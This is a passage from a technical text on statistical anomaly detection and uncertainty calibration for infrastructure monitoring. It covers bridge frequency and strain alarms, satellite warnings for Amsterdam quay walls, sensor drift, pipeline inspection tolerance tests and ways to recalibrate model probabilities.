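d² = (x − m(z))ᵀ Σ(z)⁻¹ (x − m(z))

Here x is the list of readings, z the measured conditions, m(z) the predicted readings under those conditions, and Σ(z) the *covariance matrix*, a table of how much each reading varies and how strongly each pair varies together. For one sensor, d is the number of standard deviations between the reading and its prediction.

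If two frequencies have a correlation of 0.9 and both are two standard deviations above their means, the squared Mahalanobis distance d² is 4.2, which a healthy bridge exceeds 12 percent of the time. If one is two standard deviations above its mean and the other two below, d² is 80, which practically never happens on a healthy bridge. Checking each frequency separately against a limit of three standard deviations would miss this.

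The distance is reliable only if it is computed with the right correlation for the current conditions. Suppose the correlation between two residuals is 0.9 in frost but 0.3 in mild weather. On a mild day, residuals of +1.5 and −1.5 standard deviations give a d² of 6.4, which a healthy bridge exceeds about 4 percent of the time. Using the frost correlation instead gives a d² of 45 and causes a false alarm.

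*Higher-Order Multivariate Environmental Influences in Structural Health Monitoring* (Neumann, Wittenberg and Gertheiss, 2026) found that the natural frequencies of the KW51 railway bridge, a 115-metre steel bridge near Leuven in Belgium, were most strongly correlated in cold, humid weather. An earlier paper by the same team, *Confidence Intervals for Conditional Covariances of Natural Frequencies* (2025), calculated 95 percent intervals for those correlations, and the intervals at 0°C and 10°C did not overlap. But in the team's simulations, data were scarce below freezing, and such intervals contained the true covariance far less than 95 percent of the time at those temperatures. The correction for weather is therefore least certain in the cold, when it is most needed.

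### Tests on KW51 and a bridge near Hamburg

Neumann, Wittenberg and Gertheiss (2026), in *Removal of Multivariate Environmental Influences in Structural Health Monitoring Through Conditional Covariances*, compare five ways of learning m(z) and Σ(z): a kernel method, which averages past readings from similar weather; a random forest; an additive model, which sums a separate curve for each condition; an additive model with interactions between conditions; and a neural network. They set the alarm limit at the 99.9th percentile of distances in the healthy reference period.

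A test on KW51 used hourly values of eight natural frequencies, with steel temperature and humidity as conditions. Standard corrections had produced bursts of false alarms in cold weather. These largely disappeared with a covariance that depended on the weather. After engineers began a retrofit in May 2019, the random forest raised its first alarm one to three days before the other methods, though it may also give more false alarms. The kernel method missed many of the later readings. A months-long retrofit is a deliberate change to the structure, so the test does not show how small a crack the method would find.

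The other bridge, the Vahrendorfer Stadtweg, is a 50-metre concrete bridge over a motorway. The team trained the models on data from six strain sensors, covering July 2023 to the beginning of February 2024. On 22 February 2024, engineers began placing sandbags at the middle of the bridge, adding one every ten days up to a total of 2,160 kg. The table compares the two versions of the additive model.

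| | Without interactions | With interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm limit for d² | 32.8 | 49.7 |
| False-alarm readings before the sandbags | 13 | 65 |
| First alarm after the loading began | 2 hours 40 minutes earlier | Later |

The model with interactions can represent more complicated effects of the weather, but it did worse. Neumann and colleagues suggest that the three weeks before the loading had combinations of temperature and humidity that were rare or absent in the training data. Those weeks had about 3,000 ten-minute readings, so a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm per reading implies about three false alarms. The simpler model gave roughly four times that number, and the model with interactions gave more than twenty times that number. The first true alarm may have come from the car and trailer that delivered the sandbags.

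The test shows that the method detects sandbags weighing about as much as a large car. It is weaker evidence that the method would detect cracks, because sandbags add strain directly, whereas a crack changes how the bridge responds to load.

### Thirteen false alarms a day

A normally distributed residual is more than three standard deviations from zero 0.27 percent of the time. A system that checks 200 sensors every hour makes 4,800 checks a day, so with an alarm threshold of three standard deviations, a healthy structure would produce about 13 false alarms a day, or more than 4,700 a year. Owners lose trust in a system that raises too many false alarms.

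Raising the limit to 4.5 standard deviations would reduce false alarms to about one a month if the residuals are normal, but they often have fatter tails. If they followed the Student t distribution used earlier for the pipe, with five degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation, the higher limit would still give about ten false alarms a day. The same problem appeared on the Hamburg bridge, where the healthy readings required limits for d² of 32.8 and 49.7, compared with a 99.9 percent limit of 22.5 for six sensors with normal residuals.

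Setting the limit from healthy readings, as Neumann and colleagues did, avoids assuming a distribution. But allowing only one false alarm a month from 4,800 daily checks requires a false-alarm probability of one in 144,000 per check, and a single sensor taking hourly readings needs 16 years to record 144,000 of them. As with burst tests, there are too few data to estimate such a small probability, so the engineer needs other ways to reduce false alarms.

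### What each remedy costs in delay

Any rule that raises fewer false alarms also responds more slowly to some kinds of damage. The table compares four rules for the 200 sensors. It assumes independent normal residuals and damage that shifts one sensor's residuals by three standard deviations.

| Rule | False alarms | Average time to detect the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Any reading beyond 3 standard deviations | 13 a day | 2 hours |
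| Any reading beyond 4.5 standard deviations | 1 a month | 15 hours |
| Three readings in a row beyond 3 standard deviations | 1 in 29 years | 14 hours |
| One joint test of all 200 sensors each hour | 1 in 15 days | 4 days |

A joint test combines the readings from all 200 sensors into one Mahalanobis distance, so the system makes 24 checks a day instead of 4,800. The test has no built-in delay because it needs only the current readings, but a change in one sensor is hard to see among the ordinary variation of the other 199. It works much better for damage that affects many sensors slightly. If all 200 shift by half a standard deviation, the joint test detects the change in about three hours. With separate checks, the same shift would raise the alarm rate from 0.5 to about 1.3 an hour, which an operator would hardly notice.

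The persistence rule, which waits for three readings in a row, looks best in the table because errors in successive hours are assumed to be independent. In practice they are correlated, because a cold night that the model predicts badly affects every reading until morning. If each residual has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before, the rule gives more than one false alarm a day instead of one in 29 years. The rule has to wait longer than the disturbance lasts, which means at least a day or two to ignore a cold night. That delay is acceptable for slow corrosion but not for a flood washing soil away from a pier.

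Control charts that accumulate evidence detect small, lasting shifts faster than checks on single readings. An exponentially weighted moving average, for example, might give each new residual a weight of 10 percent and the previous average 90 percent. If the residuals shift by one standard deviation, this average typically crosses its own three-standard-deviation limit after about 11 hours, whereas single readings take 44 hours on average to cross theirs. Correlated errors weaken this method too.

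Change-point detection looks for a date when the behaviour of the whole record changed. It cannot identify that date until enough later readings have arrived to distinguish a change from noise.

### Satellite warnings for Amsterdam's quay walls

*Probabilistic framework for infrastructure deformation anomaly warning using InSAR observations* (Kuai, Hao and colleagues, 2026) applies change-point detection to old canal walls. InSAR (satellite radar interferometry) compares radar images of the same place from different dates to measure, with millimetre-level accuracy, how far reflecting points have moved towards or away from the satellite. It needs no equipment on the wall, but it measures movement only since the first image, which in this study was taken in March 2016.

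The method divides each wall into as many equal regions as possible, provided that each contains points visible from both the northbound and southbound orbits. Combining the two viewing angles gives the vertical movement, on the assumption that one horizontal direction contributes nothing. The average movement of the points in a region at time t gives a mean μ, and their disagreement gives a standard deviation σ. The probability that the movement exceeds an allowed value d_max is then

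P = max{ 1 − Φ((d_max − μ) / σ), Φ((−d_max − μ) / σ) }

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the first term is for uplift and the second for settlement. If the allowed movement is 40 mm and a region has settled by 20 mm, P is 0.003 percent for a σ of 5 mm and 0.6 percent for 8 mm. The probability can therefore rise because the points disagree more, even if the average stays the same. That could mean that part of the wall is tilting, or only that the images are noisier.

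This P is not quite the probability that the region has moved too far, because it is calculated with the full σ. If all the points in a region move together, averaging them reduces the error, so the uncertainty about the movement is smaller than σ. Kuai and colleagues present the result as a way to choose walls for inspection, not as a probability of collapse.

They rejected a fixed limit on P because the satellite data begin only in 2016. One of the walls dates from about 1875, and nobody knows how far it had settled by then. A handbook limit for historic quay walls, a probability of 0.05 percent, would therefore have been applied to a measurement that left out the earlier settlement. A fixed limit on movement would also have failed, because neither of the walls that collapsed had reached it. Kuai and colleagues set that limit at 1 percent of the wall's height, which engineers normally use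 for horizontal movement.

Instead, they look for a sudden rise in P with the PELT (pruned exact linear time) algorithm. It divides the record into segments to minimise the sum of squared deviations from each segment's average plus a penalty of 0.00001 for every change point. The program runs again after each new reading, and the first change point it finds triggers a warning.

For these walls, the penalty works much like a fixed limit on P. If P has always been near zero, a single reading of p adds about p² to the squared deviations, so splitting the record is worthwhile once p² exceeds the penalty, which happens when p reaches about 0.3 percent. The warning date therefore depends on the allowed movement, as the table shows.

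| Wall | Warning, allowed movement 25% lower | Warning, as published | Warning, allowed movement 25% higher | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grimburgwal | 30 Sep 2017 | 3 Apr 2018 | 29 Oct 2018 | Collapsed 1 Sep 2020 |
| Entrepotdok | 17 Aug 2017 | 24 Nov 2017 | 5 Dec 2017 | Collapsed 11 Dec 2017 |
| Houtmankade East | 26 Jul 2016 | 3 Apr 2018 | 11 Aug 2019 | Inspectors found deformation in June 2019 |

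At Grimburgwal, about 25 metres of the wall fell into the canal. Three of the wall's five regions triggered warnings, and those three match the collapsed part. The earliest warning came from the eastern end, where the failure started, and the other two came in May and July 2020. Entrepotdok had too few suitable points for more than one region. Its warning came 17 days before the collapse, or 6 days before with the higher movement limit.

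At Houtmankade East, which did not collapse, the algorithm gave no warnings for the three regions on sound sections but gave one for a region in the older part, where inspectors later saw deformation. Kuai and colleagues' summary that the non-collapse case had no warnings is therefore true only of the sound sections. The algorithm dated the change in the older part to 25 March 2018 but detected it on 3 April. It gave no warning for the other three regions in that part, although an underwater inspection in September 2019 found structural damage there. Kuai and colleagues consider this reasonable because those regions had shown no unusual movement. Even so, the absence of a warning is weak evidence that a wall is sound.

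The study does not discuss the fact that the warning at Houtmankade East has the same date as the first one at Grimburgwal. Both records come from the same satellite, so a disturbance in one image could have affected both sites. Grimburgwal's probability kept rising until the collapse, which suggests real movement there. Checking the records of undamaged walls across the city for jumps on the same date would help to show whether the image was disturbed.

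The test was also retrospective. When Kuai and colleagues chose the penalty, they knew which walls had failed, and the processing used later images to calculate earlier movements, which a live system could not do. No instruments on the walls confirmed the vertical movements measured by satellite. The evidence on false alarms comes from five apparently sound regions, three at Houtmankade East and two at Grimburgwal, which had no warnings in about 21 region-years combined. Even if the regions were independent, that record would be compatible with a true rate of one false alarm per region every seven years, or more than 140 a year for a city with 1,000 regions. Kuai and colleagues call for tests on more walls, in other places and on other types of structure.

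### Faulty and drifting sensors

A sensor can fail suddenly, drift slowly or return noise, and each can resemble a change in the structure. In *Applied Bayesian Structural Health Monitoring*, Green and Jaspan (2023) filter out sudden faults in readings from inclinometers on slopes along the UK rail network. These instruments measure how far the ground has shifted sideways at different depths in a borehole. A Kalman filter, which estimates the current position and speed of the ground, predicts the next reading and its uncertainty. If the Mahalanobis distance between the prediction and the reading is too large, the program discards the reading. This removed a false reading from March 2020 caused by a known equipment failure.

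The same rule would discard the first reading from a real landslip. Green and Jaspan, who work for the engineering company DYWIDAG, tested their one-month forecasts only on periods without anomalies, so the results do not show how the filter behaves when a slope starts to move. It would be safer to keep the discarded reading out of the forecast but send it to an engineer.

Comparing sensors can help identify the cause. Suppose the joint test of 200 sensors gives a d² of 330 against a limit of 260, and leaving out one strain gauge reduces it to 205. That gauge is about 11 standard deviations from the value the other sensors predict, and a sensor fault is the most likely explanation. But a crack right beside the gauge would look the same, so a technician should check the gauge before anyone deletes its data. A second gauge at the same point costs little compared with that check and would usually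 show immediately whether the cause is a fault or a crack.

Drift is harder to recognise because slow damage produces the same pattern. A gauge that drifts by a tenth of a standard deviation a week reaches the three-standard-deviation limit after 30 weeks, and so might a gauge near a slowly growing crack. Driving a truck of known weight over the bridge can help distinguish drift from damage. If only the gauge's zero point has drifted, the truck adds the same measured strain as before, whereas a crack usually changes it. The test would still be misleading if the gauge's sensitivity had changed, because that also alters the measured strain.

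A faulty weather sensor affects every prediction that uses it. In the example bridge, a thermometer that reads 5°C too low raises the predicted frequency by 0.05 Hz, so each reading from the undamaged bridge appears 2.5 standard deviations too low. If the model uses the same thermometer to predict all the natural frequencies, they all seem to fall together, as they would if the whole bridge had lost stiffness. The system therefore needs at least two thermometers and an alarm for when they disagree.

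Retraining the model on recent readings would hide gradual damage along with the drift, and adjusting the intervals online can do the same. The owner should keep the original healthy period as the reference and add later data only after an inspection confirms that the structure and its sensors are sound.

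## Testing whether the stated confidence is right

Anyone can check a model's stated confidence against cases whose true values became known later, provided those cases were not used to train the model or correct its intervals.

### Coverage at several levels

Suppose the operator in the running example excavates 100 more defects, cuts out each piece of pipe and bursts it. Of the 100 measured pressures, 84 fall inside the model's 90 percent intervals (the numbers are again invented). If the model is calibrated and the cases are independent, the number inside follows a binomial distribution:

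P(84 or fewer) = Σ C(100, i) × 0.9^i × 0.1^(100 − i), summed over i from 0 to 84

This comes to about 4 percent, so bad luck is possible but overconfidence is more likely. A reviewer should repeat the check at other confidence levels.

| Stated level | Pressures inside | Chance that a calibrated model does this badly or worse |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44 | 14% |
| 80% | 73 | 6% |
| 90% | 84 | 4% |
| 95% | 91 | 6% |
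| 99% | 97 | 8% |

All five rows use the same 100 pipes, so their chances can't be multiplied together. The rows point in the same direction, but the evidence is still limited. The true coverage of the 90 percent intervals could plausibly be from 75 to 91 percent. If it is 84 percent, a test on 100 pipes that rejects calibrated models 5 percent of the time will reject this model only slightly more than half the time.

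The binomial formula fails if the defects come in clusters. Suppose the crew measured ten defects on each of ten lengths of pipe, and results on the same length have a correlation of 0.3. The 100 defects then carry about as much information as 27 independent ones, and a calibrated model would score 84 percent or lower about 15 percent of the time.

### The reliability diagram and the PIT histogram

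A *reliability diagram* plots the observed share against the stated probability. A calibrated model gives points on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's intervals give points below it, as all five rows of the table would. The *expected calibration error* condenses the diagram into one number, the weighted average gap between the two:

ECE = Σ w_j |observed_j − stated_j|

With equal weights, the table gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 5 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated model would still have an average ECE of about 2.4 points on 100 cases, so an ECE means little without the number of cases.

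For yes-or-no events, such as whether an echo comes from a real crack, the reviewer groups the predictions by stated probability and compares each group's average probability with the share of its echoes that came from real cracks. The middle groups are often nearly empty. If only 2 percent of echoes get a probability between 10 and 90 percent, 100 randomly chosen digs will include about two of them. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026), which checks a model that reads police crash reports, deals with this by choosing cases to verify from across the model's probability range. An estimate for the whole population then has to weight each case by how many cases it represents.

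Neither coverage nor the ECE reveals on which side the misses fall. The *probability integral transform* (PIT) does. For each case the reviewer calculates

u = F(y)

where F is the model's cumulative distribution and y is the measured value. If the model predicts 750 psi with a standard deviation of 73.5 psi and the pipe bursts at 640 psi, u is 0.07, because the model gave a 7 percent chance to a pressure that low or lower. A calibrated model produces u values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their histogram is flat. A U shape means overconfidence, a hump means underconfidence, and a slope means bias.

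Suppose the 100 pipes give these counts in ten equal bins, from weakest relative to the prediction to strongest: 20, 12, 11, 10, 9, 8, 8, 7, 7, 8. The first bin has the most pipes, which is dangerous because those pipes are much weaker than predicted. Of the 16 pipes outside their 90 percent intervals, 12 were weaker than the lower end, but the model implied about five. A calibrated model would produce 12 or more about 0.4 percent of the time, so this is much stronger evidence of miscalibration than the 4 percent from the coverage test.

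This also changes the risk estimate. Unbiased errors with 17 percent more spread than stated would produce the same coverage table and give the example pipe a 4.1 percent probability of failure. But the histogram fits errors in which pipes are on average 24 psi weaker than predicted and the spread is 12 percent larger than stated, which gives a 6.4 percent probability.

Engineers who validate simulations have long used the same quantity under the name *u-pooling*, as Nemani and colleagues point out. They sort the u values, plot their cumulative share, and measure the area between that curve and the diagonal. Here the area is about 0.08, compared with about 0.03 from chance alone.

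### Scores that combine calibration and sharpness

A *proper score* is a penalty that a forecaster minimises on average by stating their real beliefs. The *log score* is the negative logarithm of the probability density that the model gave to the measured value:

log score = −log f(y)

For a normal distribution this equals log σ + (y − μ)² / 2σ² plus a constant, the same penalty that trains networks to output a variance. The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) compares the whole cumulative distribution with a step at the measured value:

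CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

The term 1{x ≥ y} is 1 when the pressure x is at or above the measured pressure y, and 0 otherwise. The CRPS has the same units as the prediction, here psi, and equals the absolute error when the prediction is a single number. Lower is better for both scores.

The table compares two models that both predict 750 psi, with the constant in the log score left out.

| Stated standard deviation | Pipe bursts at 750 psi | Pipe bursts at 640 psi |
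|---|---|---|
| 73.5 psi | Log score 4.3, CRPS 17 psi | Log score 5.4, CRPS 73 psi |
| 30 psi | Log score 3.4, CRPS 7 psi | Log score 10.1, CRPS 93 psi |

The more confident model scores better when it is right. Two perfect predictions offset one miss of 110 psi under the CRPS, but more than five are needed under the log score. The log score is therefore the better choice when a decision depends on rare large errors, although one wrongly recorded excavation can dominate the score.

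Scores can also distinguish between models that calibration checks cannot tell apart. In the simulation from Gneiting and colleagues described earlier, both forecasters were calibrated, but one ignored the available information. The informed forecaster's average CRPS was 0.56, and the other's was 0.80.

A score does not show what is wrong with a model and has no natural pass mark, so it is mainly useful for comparing models on the same cases. Nemani and colleagues recommend checking accuracy and uncertainty separately, citing a study of classification networks in which further training improved accuracy but worsened the log score.

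### Error among the most certain predictions

A model's uncertainty should be largest where its errors are largest. To test this, the reviewer sorts the cases by stated uncertainty, removes them a few percent at a time, starting with the most uncertain, and plots the typical error of the rest. Nemani and colleagues call this a *sparsification plot*. For a good model, the curve falls as cases are removed. The best possible curve comes from removing the cases with the largest actual errors first, and removing cases at random gives a flat line.

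The previous example of conformal intervals had 80 clean and 20 corroded defects, with typical errors of 58 and 130 psi, and 78 psi over all 100. If the model is least certain about corroded pipe, removing the 20 least certain cases lowers the typical error to 58 psi. If its uncertainty is unrelated to corrosion, the error stays near 78 psi. With the ensemble whose members agreed most about corroded pipe, removing the 40 cases with the most disagreement would raise the error to 89 psi.

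The curve depends only on the order of the cases, so halving every standard deviation would not change it. It has to be used with the coverage check.

### Why coverage and width can still mislead

A method that predicts 0 to 10,000 psi for nine pipes in ten and 0 to 1 psi for the tenth has exactly 90 percent coverage. Its intervals are useless, as their average width shows. Researchers therefore usually report coverage and average width together and prefer the method with the narrower intervals.

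*Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (Min, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparing methods by coverage and average interval width can also mislead. In its example, 60 percent of patients recover within four years and 80 percent within five. Alice tells every patient "0 to 4 years". Bob tells three-quarters of patients, chosen at random, "0 to 5 years" and the rest "0 to 0". Both reach 60 percent coverage (for Bob, 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6), but Bob's average width is 3.75 years and Alice's is 4. Bob therefore scores better, although he tells a quarter of his patients that they will recover at once.

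The method works when a small increase in interval width greatly increases coverage. It fails when the sizes of the errors follow a normal distribution, and Min and colleagues had to add an artificial bias to their data to imitate a poorly specified model. With this bias added, the method narrowed the average interval on nine of ten public datasets, by up to 5 percent, with essentially unchanged coverage.

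Nobody would use Bob's method on purpose, but complicated methods may contain similar randomness by accident, for instance when a developer retrains the part that scales the intervals and reports the best run. Min and colleagues propose measuring *interval stability*, the variance of an interval's width across reruns of the method on the same case with the same calibration data. This variance is zero for the plain conformal method and well above zero for Bob's.

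Interval stability is also zero for any method without randomness, including one that always makes the intervals for corroded pipes far too narrow. A more general check is to group the intervals by width and compute the coverage of each group. None of Bob's zero-width intervals would contain the true recovery time, and the narrow intervals for corroded pipes would have low coverage too.

### Unity plots

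Pipeline engineers check coverage with a *unity plot*, which has the defect depth reported by the inspection tool on the horizontal axis and the depth measured in the ditch on the vertical axis, both as a percentage of the wall thickness. Perfect readings lie on the 45-degree line. Harper, McMahan and colleagues write in *Engineering Statistical Analysis and Visualization* that inspection companies most commonly specify that 80 percent of readings will be within 10 percentage points of the true depth. Engineers call the 10 points the *tolerance* and the 80 percent the *certainty*. This specification is an 80 percent prediction interval with the same width for every defect, and its coverage is the share of plotted points within 10 percentage points of the line.

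API 1163, the American Petroleum Institute's standard for inspection systems, turns the plot into a test. Its second edition counts the x readings out of n that are within tolerance and calculates an upper confidence bound on the true share:

ñ = n + z², p̃ = (x + z²/2) / ñ, upper bound = p̃ + z √(p̃(1 − p̃) / ñ)

With z = 1.645 the bound has 95 percent confidence, and the tool passes if the bound is at least 80 percent. With ten readings, six within tolerance are enough to pass. A tool that is within tolerance only 60 percent of the time would pass about 63 percent of the time after ten measurements, but less than 1 percent of the time after 100. A pass based on a few excavations is therefore weak evidence that the tool is as accurate as stated. Harper and colleagues add that the test discards information, because a perfect reading counts the same as one that is barely within tolerance.

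The third edition of API 1163 calculates both ends of the confidence interval and separates clear failures from inconclusive results, according to *API 1163 3rd Edition*, a guide from Irth, a company that sells pipeline software. Tom Bubenik, an engineer who helped edit that edition, applied it to 100 past inspections with about 14,000 measurements. In Pipeline Things' *Statistically Speaking... We Have a Problem* (2025), a podcast interview, Bubenik reports that 13 inspections had too few measurements, 40 failed outright and 20 to 25 passed. He attributes the failures to companies setting specifications with idealised test defects, which are easier to size than real corrosion. His firm had already analysed these inspections for other reasons, so they may have more problems than inspections in general.

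Irth's own records also look poor. Only one of 21 inspection companies in them met the usual specification of 10 points at 80 percent.

Field measurements of excavated features have errors too. If the tool and the field gauge each have a tolerance of 10 points and their errors are independent, the combined tolerance is about 14 points. A fair comparison needs this wider band, but it also makes the test easier to pass. *Improving confidence in ILI data through in field verification*, from the inspection company ROSEN, recommends accurate field measurement with a known tolerance because a few excavated features are used to judge thousands.

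### Defects that nobody dug up

A unity plot has the same selection bias as conformal intervals set from excavated defects, even when the tool meets its specification. Suppose the true depths in a pipeline average 30 percent of the wall with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the tool adds random error with a standard deviation of 7.8 points, which puts 80 percent of its readings within tolerance. Defects measured at 60 percent are only about 49 percent deep on average, because such a high reading usually includes a positive error. Only 41 percent of those readings are within tolerance. Defects measured at 15 percent, which stay in the ground, are about 21 percent deep on average.

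This bias could account for part of Bubenik's failure rate, since operators chose those excavations by their normal procedures and probably favoured deep readings.

*Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen, 2022) studies the same problem in hospitals, where doctors order tests only for some patients. If the choice of whom to test depends only on information that the model has, calibration estimates remain valid for the kinds of patients who were tested, but measures of how well the model separates positive from negative cases can be wrong. In the paper's simulation, a model that found 75 percent of positive cases appeared to find 63 percent when the tested cases were mostly hard and 85 percent when they were mostly easy.

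If the choice of which cases to examine depends on the outcome, calibration estimates also go wrong. Suppose a model correctly gives each pipe in a group a 1 percent chance of failure. Investigators examine every pipe that fails but only one in 20 that does not. About 17 percent of the examined pipes have failed, so the correct model looks far too confident that pipes will survive.

Random checks are again the remedy. Corbin and colleagues tested combining them with the other checks by weighting each result by one over its chance of selection, and this recovered the true performance in the hospital simulations. An operator could excavate a random 5 percent of the defects that its rules would leave alone and count each as 20. With 900 such defects, that means 45 excavations, or $6.75 million at the example's price. Because each one counts 20 times, a single odd result would move the estimate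 considerably.

Some defects never reach the plot because the tool does not report anything below a minimum depth, so the shallow defects that do appear are disproportionately ones it over-read. *Estimating Measurement Performance With Truncated Data Sets* (Skow, 2022) presents a model that corrects for the missing defects. Skow's follow-up, *Using Detection Performance to Assess Outlier Sizing on Truncated Data Sets*, found that the model overcorrects when the tool badly under-reads a defect, because it assumes that each such reading represents many similar defects the tool missed. The improved version includes the tool's probability of detecting a defect of that size.

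### Three thousand cases for one in a thousand

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent gives an upper bound on the rate with 95 percent confidence:

p ≈ 3 / n

A hundred pipes without a failure therefore show only that the failure rate is probably below 3 percent. Supporting a claim of 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 cases without a failure, which would cost $450 million in excavations, or about 4,700 cases if one fails. The example's 0.3 percent threshold needs 1,000 cases without a failure. A finite conformal limit needs only 333, but it does not give the same confidence for the particular set of pipes.

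No operator will excavate 3,000 defects for a test, so other evidence has to stand in for failures, and each kind needs an assumption:

- *Near misses* are pipes that held but burst well below the prediction. They are more common than failures, and an analyst can fit a curve to them and extend it to the failure limit. This assumes that the curve keeps its shape beyond the data, which is the same difficulty as choosing between a normal and a Student t distribution.
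- *Laboratory tests* assume that artificial defects behave like real ones. The direction of the error is hard to guess. Idealised defects flatter inspection tools, according to Bubenik, while machined patches made the strength formula in Chauhan and Brister's burst tests look worse than real corrosion did.
- *Simulation* supplies any number of cases but tests the model only against the simulator. Trivedi and Nord (2025), in *On the Need to Align Intent and Implementation in Uncertainty Quantification*, recommend deliberately introducing plausible errors into the simulator and measuring how the stated uncertainty responds.
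- *Pooled fleets* assume that other owners' assets resemble one's own.

The assumption about pooling is the easiest to test, and it often fails. *State of Integrity at PPIM 2025* (2025), by the pipeline inspection trade association PPSA, covers 81,497 defects that have both a tool depth and a field depth, drawn from records that Irth now owns. The share of readings within 20 points of the field depth ranged from 54.5 percent for one inspection company to 96.1 percent for another, so an average over all companies describes neither. Performance also fell between 2020 and 2024. PPSA suggests that more accurate laser measurements in the ditch may have exposed old errors, or that operators now choose defects that are harder to size. Pooling can also hide a weak group. If 3,000 pooled cases contain no failures but only 300 of them are corroded, the bound for corroded pipe depends on those 300 cases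 and is 1 percent.

### Repairing the probabilities

When the checks find miscalibration, a developer can often correct the stated probabilities without retraining the model. *Temperature scaling* divides the log-odds of every probability by one constant T, chosen to give the best log score on held-out cases:

log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = log(p / (1 − p)) / T

With a T of 1.5, a stated 10 percent becomes 19 percent and a stated 0.3 percent becomes 2 percent, while 50 percent stays the same. The method therefore cannot correct a model that is biased in one direction. *Platt scaling* can correct this bias by adding a second constant. For a predicted quantity such as burst pressure, the equivalent correction is to multiply every standard deviation by the same factor and, if necessary, shift every mean.

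*Isotonic regression* assumes no formula. It replaces each stated probability with the frequency observed on held-out cases, while making sure that a higher stated probability never gets a lower corrected one. In the running example, six of the 100 pipes burst at or below the pressure where the model put the chance of failure at 2.1 percent, so the corrected failure probability is about 6 percent. With only six cases, the true figure could be anywhere from 2 to 13 percent, but that whole range is above the 0.3 percent threshold.

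The same method is dangerous for stronger pipes. If the smallest u among the 100 pipes is 0.002, isotonic regression turns every stated probability below 0.2 percent into zero. The operator should set a minimum for the corrected values, and 3/n is a natural choice.

Nemani and colleagues report that the held-out set typically needs to be 20 to 50 percent of the size of the training set. They also report that one comparison of methods for correcting the confidence of classification networks found temperature scaling, which fits a single constant, the simplest and most effective. With 100 excavations, one constant is about as much as the data can support. Rescaling by one constant does not change the order of the predictions, so a model that ranks corroded pipes as safe will still do so afterward.

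Bubenik proposes a similar repair for inspections that fail the API test. The operator would widen the tolerance from 10 points to 11, 15 or 20 until the inspection passes, instead of rejecting it. This is more sensible than discarding usable data. But a test with only ten measurements is so easy to pass that the smallest passing tolerance is likely to be too small, so the operator should check it against a new set of excavations.

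### Two meanings of "95 percent"

Trivedi and Nord complain that reports often calculate uncertainty in one sense and use it in another. In the *frequentist* sense, 95 percent means that if a method were used on many cases, 95 percent of its intervals would contain the true value. In the *Bayesian* sense, it means a belief, based on the data and prior assumptions, that there is a 95 percent chance a particular pipe's value lies in a particular interval. Coverage tests check the frequentist claim directly. Bayesian intervals can follow correctly from their assumptions and still fail these tests.

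The pipeline industry uses confusing phrases such as "80 percent certainty at 95 percent confidence". The 80 percent is the share of readings within tolerance, and the 95 percent concerns whether the sample was large enough to support that share.

Suppose 100 pipes have shown no failures. The frequentist 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is 3 percent, meaning that a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95 percent of the time. A Bayesian analyst who starts from a prior centred on 0.1 percent, based on industry experience, gets a 95 percent upper bound of 0.27 percent from the same pipes, just below the threshold for digging. Both calculations are correct, but the prior counts as much as 999 pipes without a failure, so a reviewer should ask for the evidence behind it.

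## Handling conditions the model has not seen

Good coverage on 100 excavated pipes is evidence only about pipes like those 100. Over decades in service, a structure will be exposed to conditions that nobody tested, and owners also use models from one structure on another. Some of these changes show up in the model's inputs.

| Change | Trace in the inputs | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Record frost | Clear, if the model receives the temperature | Weather records |
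| Heavier traffic | Larger strain peaks | Truck weights, permits |
| Repair | A sudden step in many readings, which can look like damage | Work order |
| Replacement sensor | A step in one channel, or almost nothing | Maintenance log |
| Damage type absent from training | Sometimes none, because the signal resembles a known type | Inspection |
| Move to another structure | Usually a shift in every reading | The owner knows |

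If the readings stay in their usual range but their relation to the true values changes, as happened to the air-quality sensor in the comparison by Lawal and colleagues, only measurements of the true values can reveal the change. The maintenance log is more reliable than any algorithm for identifying repairs and new sensors, so a work order should suspend the model's confidence estimates until someone has checked them.

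### Why the stated uncertainty can stay small

A network that outputs a variance can only extrapolate it to unfamiliar cases, so the variance may rise or fall. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, propose a Bayesian network whose prior depends on the new inputs, so that uncertainty increases far from the training data. They report that it gives much better uncertainty estimates than conventional methods.

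*Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of El Niño forecasts, concludes that disagreement between the networks in an ensemble grows as conditions shift, while a single network's own variance estimate becomes less reliable. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) finds that disagreement accounts for most of the increase in total uncertainty under shift. Disagreement rose most in ordinary deep ensembles, less with Monte Carlo dropout, and least in BatchEnsemble, a kind of ensemble that needs less computation.

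An ensemble's spread may increase far too little outside the range of its training data. In an invented example, five networks trained on defects up to 60 percent of the wall thickness all predict a failure pressure of 700 psi at 50 percent depth. For each additional percentage point of depth, their predictions fall by 4, 4.25, 4.5, 4.75 and 5 psi respectively. At 80 percent depth they predict 550 to 580 psi, with a standard deviation of about 11 psi. If strength falls faster at greater depths and the true figure is 480 psi, the average prediction is 85 psi too high, about eight times the standard deviation. All five networks extrapolate in a straight line, so the standard deviation reflects only the differences between their slopes.

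*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) reports experiments in which the randomness of training, the only source of difference between an ensemble's members, appears to cause most of the uncertainty that comes from limited data. This result is more favourable to ensembles than that of Jiménez and colleagues.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A separate test can compare each new input with the training data before anyone uses the prediction. Developers commonly use one of three measures.

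*Distance in feature space* is how far the new input lies from the training cases, often measured as the same Mahalanobis distance that damage alarms use. Developers often measure it on a network's internal features instead of the raw signal, but a network that learned only to size cracks may have discarded the part of the echo that would reveal a loose coating.

*Disagreement between models* needs no extra training if an ensemble already exists, but it misses whatever the members have in common.

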